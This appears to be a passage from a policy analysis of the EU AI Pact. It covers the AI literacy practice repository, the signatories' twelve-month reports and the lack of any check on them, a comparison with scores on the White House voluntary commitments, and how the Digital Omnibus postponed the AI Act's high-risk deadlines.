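The network's most tangible product is a public collection of AI literacy practices, which the Commission calls a "living repository". The AI Office launched it on 4 February 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Artificial Intelligence Office launched living repository to foster learning and exchange*), two days after AI literacy became a legal duty. The first compilation, by the EU AI Office (2025), sorts the practices by whether an organisation had fully introduced, partly introduced or only planned them.

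One entry came from Anekanta AI, a company that helps businesses govern their use of AI. Security On Screen's *AI Pact’s Living Repository highlights Anekanta®AI’s role in AI literacy*, a piece of company publicity, describes literacy work for senior leaders that combines training with governance and risk management. The European Commission says the AI Office gathered the practices from signatories, but Anekanta was not on the list of signatories in July 2026, so the AI Office may also have drawn on the wider network.

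The collection of AI literacy practices had just over 20 entries when the AI Office launched a survey to find more, according to a notice on a website of Malta's digital authority, the MDIA. By November 2025 it had more than 40, including some from the public sector, and users could filter them by type of organisation and practice (European Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices*). The Commission also published an analysis of the practices with ARISA, an EU-funded skills project. One reader commented that organisations with more mature AI governance tended to have more structured training in this analysis, but that it was unclear which leads to the other.

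The AI Office warns that copying a practice does not automatically make a company compliant with the Act. The effort to share examples now extends beyond the Pact, because the Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026 to require the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply with the literacy requirement.

### What the companies reported

The Commission invited signatories to present their progress at an event in Brussels on 15 December 2025. By then the AI Office had received 105 twelve-month reports. Fewer than half of the signatories had reported, but many had joined later and did not have to report yet. The early lists named between 115 and 125 companies, so if most of the reports came from them, most of the reports due had arrived.

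The Commission saw "strong progress" on AI literacy. Companies had run awareness campaigns, written guidelines for everyday AI use and given staff training specific to their jobs. Many had adapted processes they already used to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and larger companies had shared tools and expertise with smaller ones. Many companies had also widened their plans or brought them forward, often after talking to other participants. This finding is the best sign that the Pact itself changed what companies did, although the Commission gives no numbers or examples.

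The companies also reported difficulties. They needed timely standards and guidance, and found it hard to work out how the Act fits with other laws. Some worried about how AI and the rules for it would develop. Others struggled to raise awareness of the Act or to balance compliance with innovation.

Jus Mundi, a Paris company that makes AI tools for legal research, published its own account of the event, *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary* (Lam, 2026). Lam adds that companies found it essential to involve people from several disciplines when they mapped their AI systems. Participants also discussed research from the London School of Economics, in which employees using AI tools gained about five hours a week without training and eleven with it. This supports training staff, but it does not show that the Pact led anyone to do more of it. Lam describes Jus Mundi's reasons for joining and its educational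 partnerships, but does not say whether the company had finished mapping its own systems.

### How much the reports prove

According to the Commission, all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the three core commitments. The Commission does not explain how it knew this about the more than 120 companies that had not yet reported. The claim is also modest, since a company could start a process by holding one meeting. It does not say how many companies had adopted a governance strategy or finished their lists of high-risk systems.

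The strong progress on AI literacy is hard to credit to the Pact because the law had already required AI literacy for ten months. Progress on high-risk systems would be better evidence because no company had a legal duty to act on those yet, but the Commission gives few details about that progress.

The European Commission's two summaries also differ on what the more ambitious companies did. In its news article, the Commission says that more than half of the signatories went beyond the core commitments with measures such as better human oversight and risk mitigation. In its one-page overview, it says that they did so by contributing to the literacy repository, supporting small firms and adapting GDPR processes. None of these three activities is among the seventeen additional commitments.

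There is no sign that anyone checks the reports. The Commission says their main purpose is to offer "insights and transparency", and its web page on the Pact mentions no audit or other verification. The news article and the overview cover all the companies together, so readers cannot compare what a particular company promised with what it did.

Outside researchers could fill this gap, but they have published little that helps so far. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues, 2025) recommends joining the Pact for its peer learning, support and visibility, but does not test whether members prepare better than other organisations. It also warns that companies can turn compliance into a box-ticking exercise that looks good but misses real harms. Unchecked reports would not reveal whether this had happened.

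### A comparison with the White House commitments

In a similar American scheme, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including promises to test their models for dangerous capabilities and protect them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked these independently in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

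The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks.

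Nine of the sixteen companies have also signed the AI Pact, and their scores ranged from 37% for the data analytics company Palantir to 83% for OpenAI. Companies that make the same promise can evidently differ widely in what they do about it, or at least in what they disclose. The Commission's statement that all signatories have made a start does not show any such differences.

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be specific, suit each company's role and allow the public to verify them. They suggest that companies publish a report after six months that makes clear whether the commitments led them to change anything. The Pact follows some of this advice by having separate lists for developers and deployers and calling for a report, but its wording is often vague. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, largely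 because of vague wording, and anyone scoring phrases like "best efforts" would have the same problem.

### How the Digital Omnibus moved the deadlines

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force*). That was six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started to apply.

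In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. A company that follows the standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's research service reports that Europe's standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Companies that wanted to comply early had to do so without the technical detail the standards were meant to provide.

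Each pledge lasts until the matching part of the Act applies. The table shows how the changed deadlines affect the pledges of a company that signed on 25 September 2024.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | How long the matching pledge lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but the duty is weaker | 4 months |
| Transparency, including labelling | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but existing content generators had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output | 22 months, or 26 for marking by existing generators |
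| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 38 months instead of 22 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 46 months instead of 34 |

Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reported during the negotiations that the Commission's proposal would replace the mandatory literacy requirement. The legislators softened the duty but did not turn it back into a voluntary pledge. The German learning platform AI Campus welcomed the softer version as a pragmatic adjustment (AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026)).

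The law has overtaken the pledges on AI literacy, labelling and chatbots, so the pledges on high-risk systems now matter most. But the pledge text provides for only one report, after twelve months. A company that reported in December 2025 could go almost two years without reporting again before the first high-risk duties apply.

Some systems covered by pledges may never have to meet the high-risk rules. The rules will not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design changes significantly after that date. The Act always included this exception, but the Omnibus moved the cut-off date along with the deadlines. If a firm starts selling a CV-screening program in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, its pledges on the program will end a month later and the high-risk duties will not replace them, even if the firm sells the same program to new customers. Systems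 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The delay also meant that companies that had prepared for August 2026 paid for the work sixteen months before they had to, while their competitors could wait. Bartoletti (2026) argues in a TechRadar opinion article, *The AI Act's longer runway is an opportunity to build governance*, that companies should use the extra time to build governance that outlasts shifting deadlines. This is sensible advice for companies that expect customers or courts to ask about their AI anyway, but those that care only about the legal deadline now have less reason to start early.

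### Did the signatories help to delay the law?

Signatories told the Commission what it cost them to prepare for the Act. The Commission says this feedback contributed to its proposal for the Omnibus, the law that postponed compliance.

The Commission presents this as useful learning, because signatories had tried to apply the rules and could tell it which ones were unclear or expensive. The European Parliament said the simplification measures would support companies while keeping the Act's main provisions.

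A more critical reading is that companies used a scheme for early compliance to argue for later and weaker rules. This would fit Brando Benifei's warning in 2023 about voluntary substitutes for binding law. But no one obviously champions this reading, and critics of the Omnibus have instead criticized the EU institutions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, Brussels only gave itself more time. Civil society groups, by contrast, urged EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the Act, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

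The evidence for the critical reading is fairly weak on the deadlines. The standards were late regardless of what the signatories said, and the EU would probably have had to postpone the high-risk duties even without the Pact. Companies that had already invested in compliance also had a reason to oppose a delay, since it would help competitors that had done nothing.

The feedback may have had more influence on the literacy duty. The legislators justify the softer version partly by citing "experience shared by stakeholders". They do not name the stakeholders, but the signatories had more experience with AI literacy than with most other parts of the Act.

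The order of events makes their influence harder to trace. The Commission published its proposal almost four weeks before the anniversary event, so any feedback that shaped it must have come from early reports or other exchanges. The Commission has not explained which parts of the proposal it changed as a result. The companies also had an interest in lower costs, while job applicants and other people affected by high-risk systems had no comparable role in Pillar II. The Act's official Advisory Forum is more balanced. In November 2026 its members elected two co-chairs, one from the Pact signatory Starkdata to represent commercial views and one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views.

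### The Pact since August 2026

The Pact has continued past the date when most of the Act was originally due to apply. In October 2026 the European Commission still presented it as a current initiative on its main page about the Act, alongside the newer help desk. Companies can sign the pledges until the Act fully applies, so the Omnibus also extended the Pact by a year, to August 2028.

In July 2026, the Commission's web page on the Pact gave no updated number of reports, although the roughly 200 companies that had joined by spring 2025 should have reported by then.
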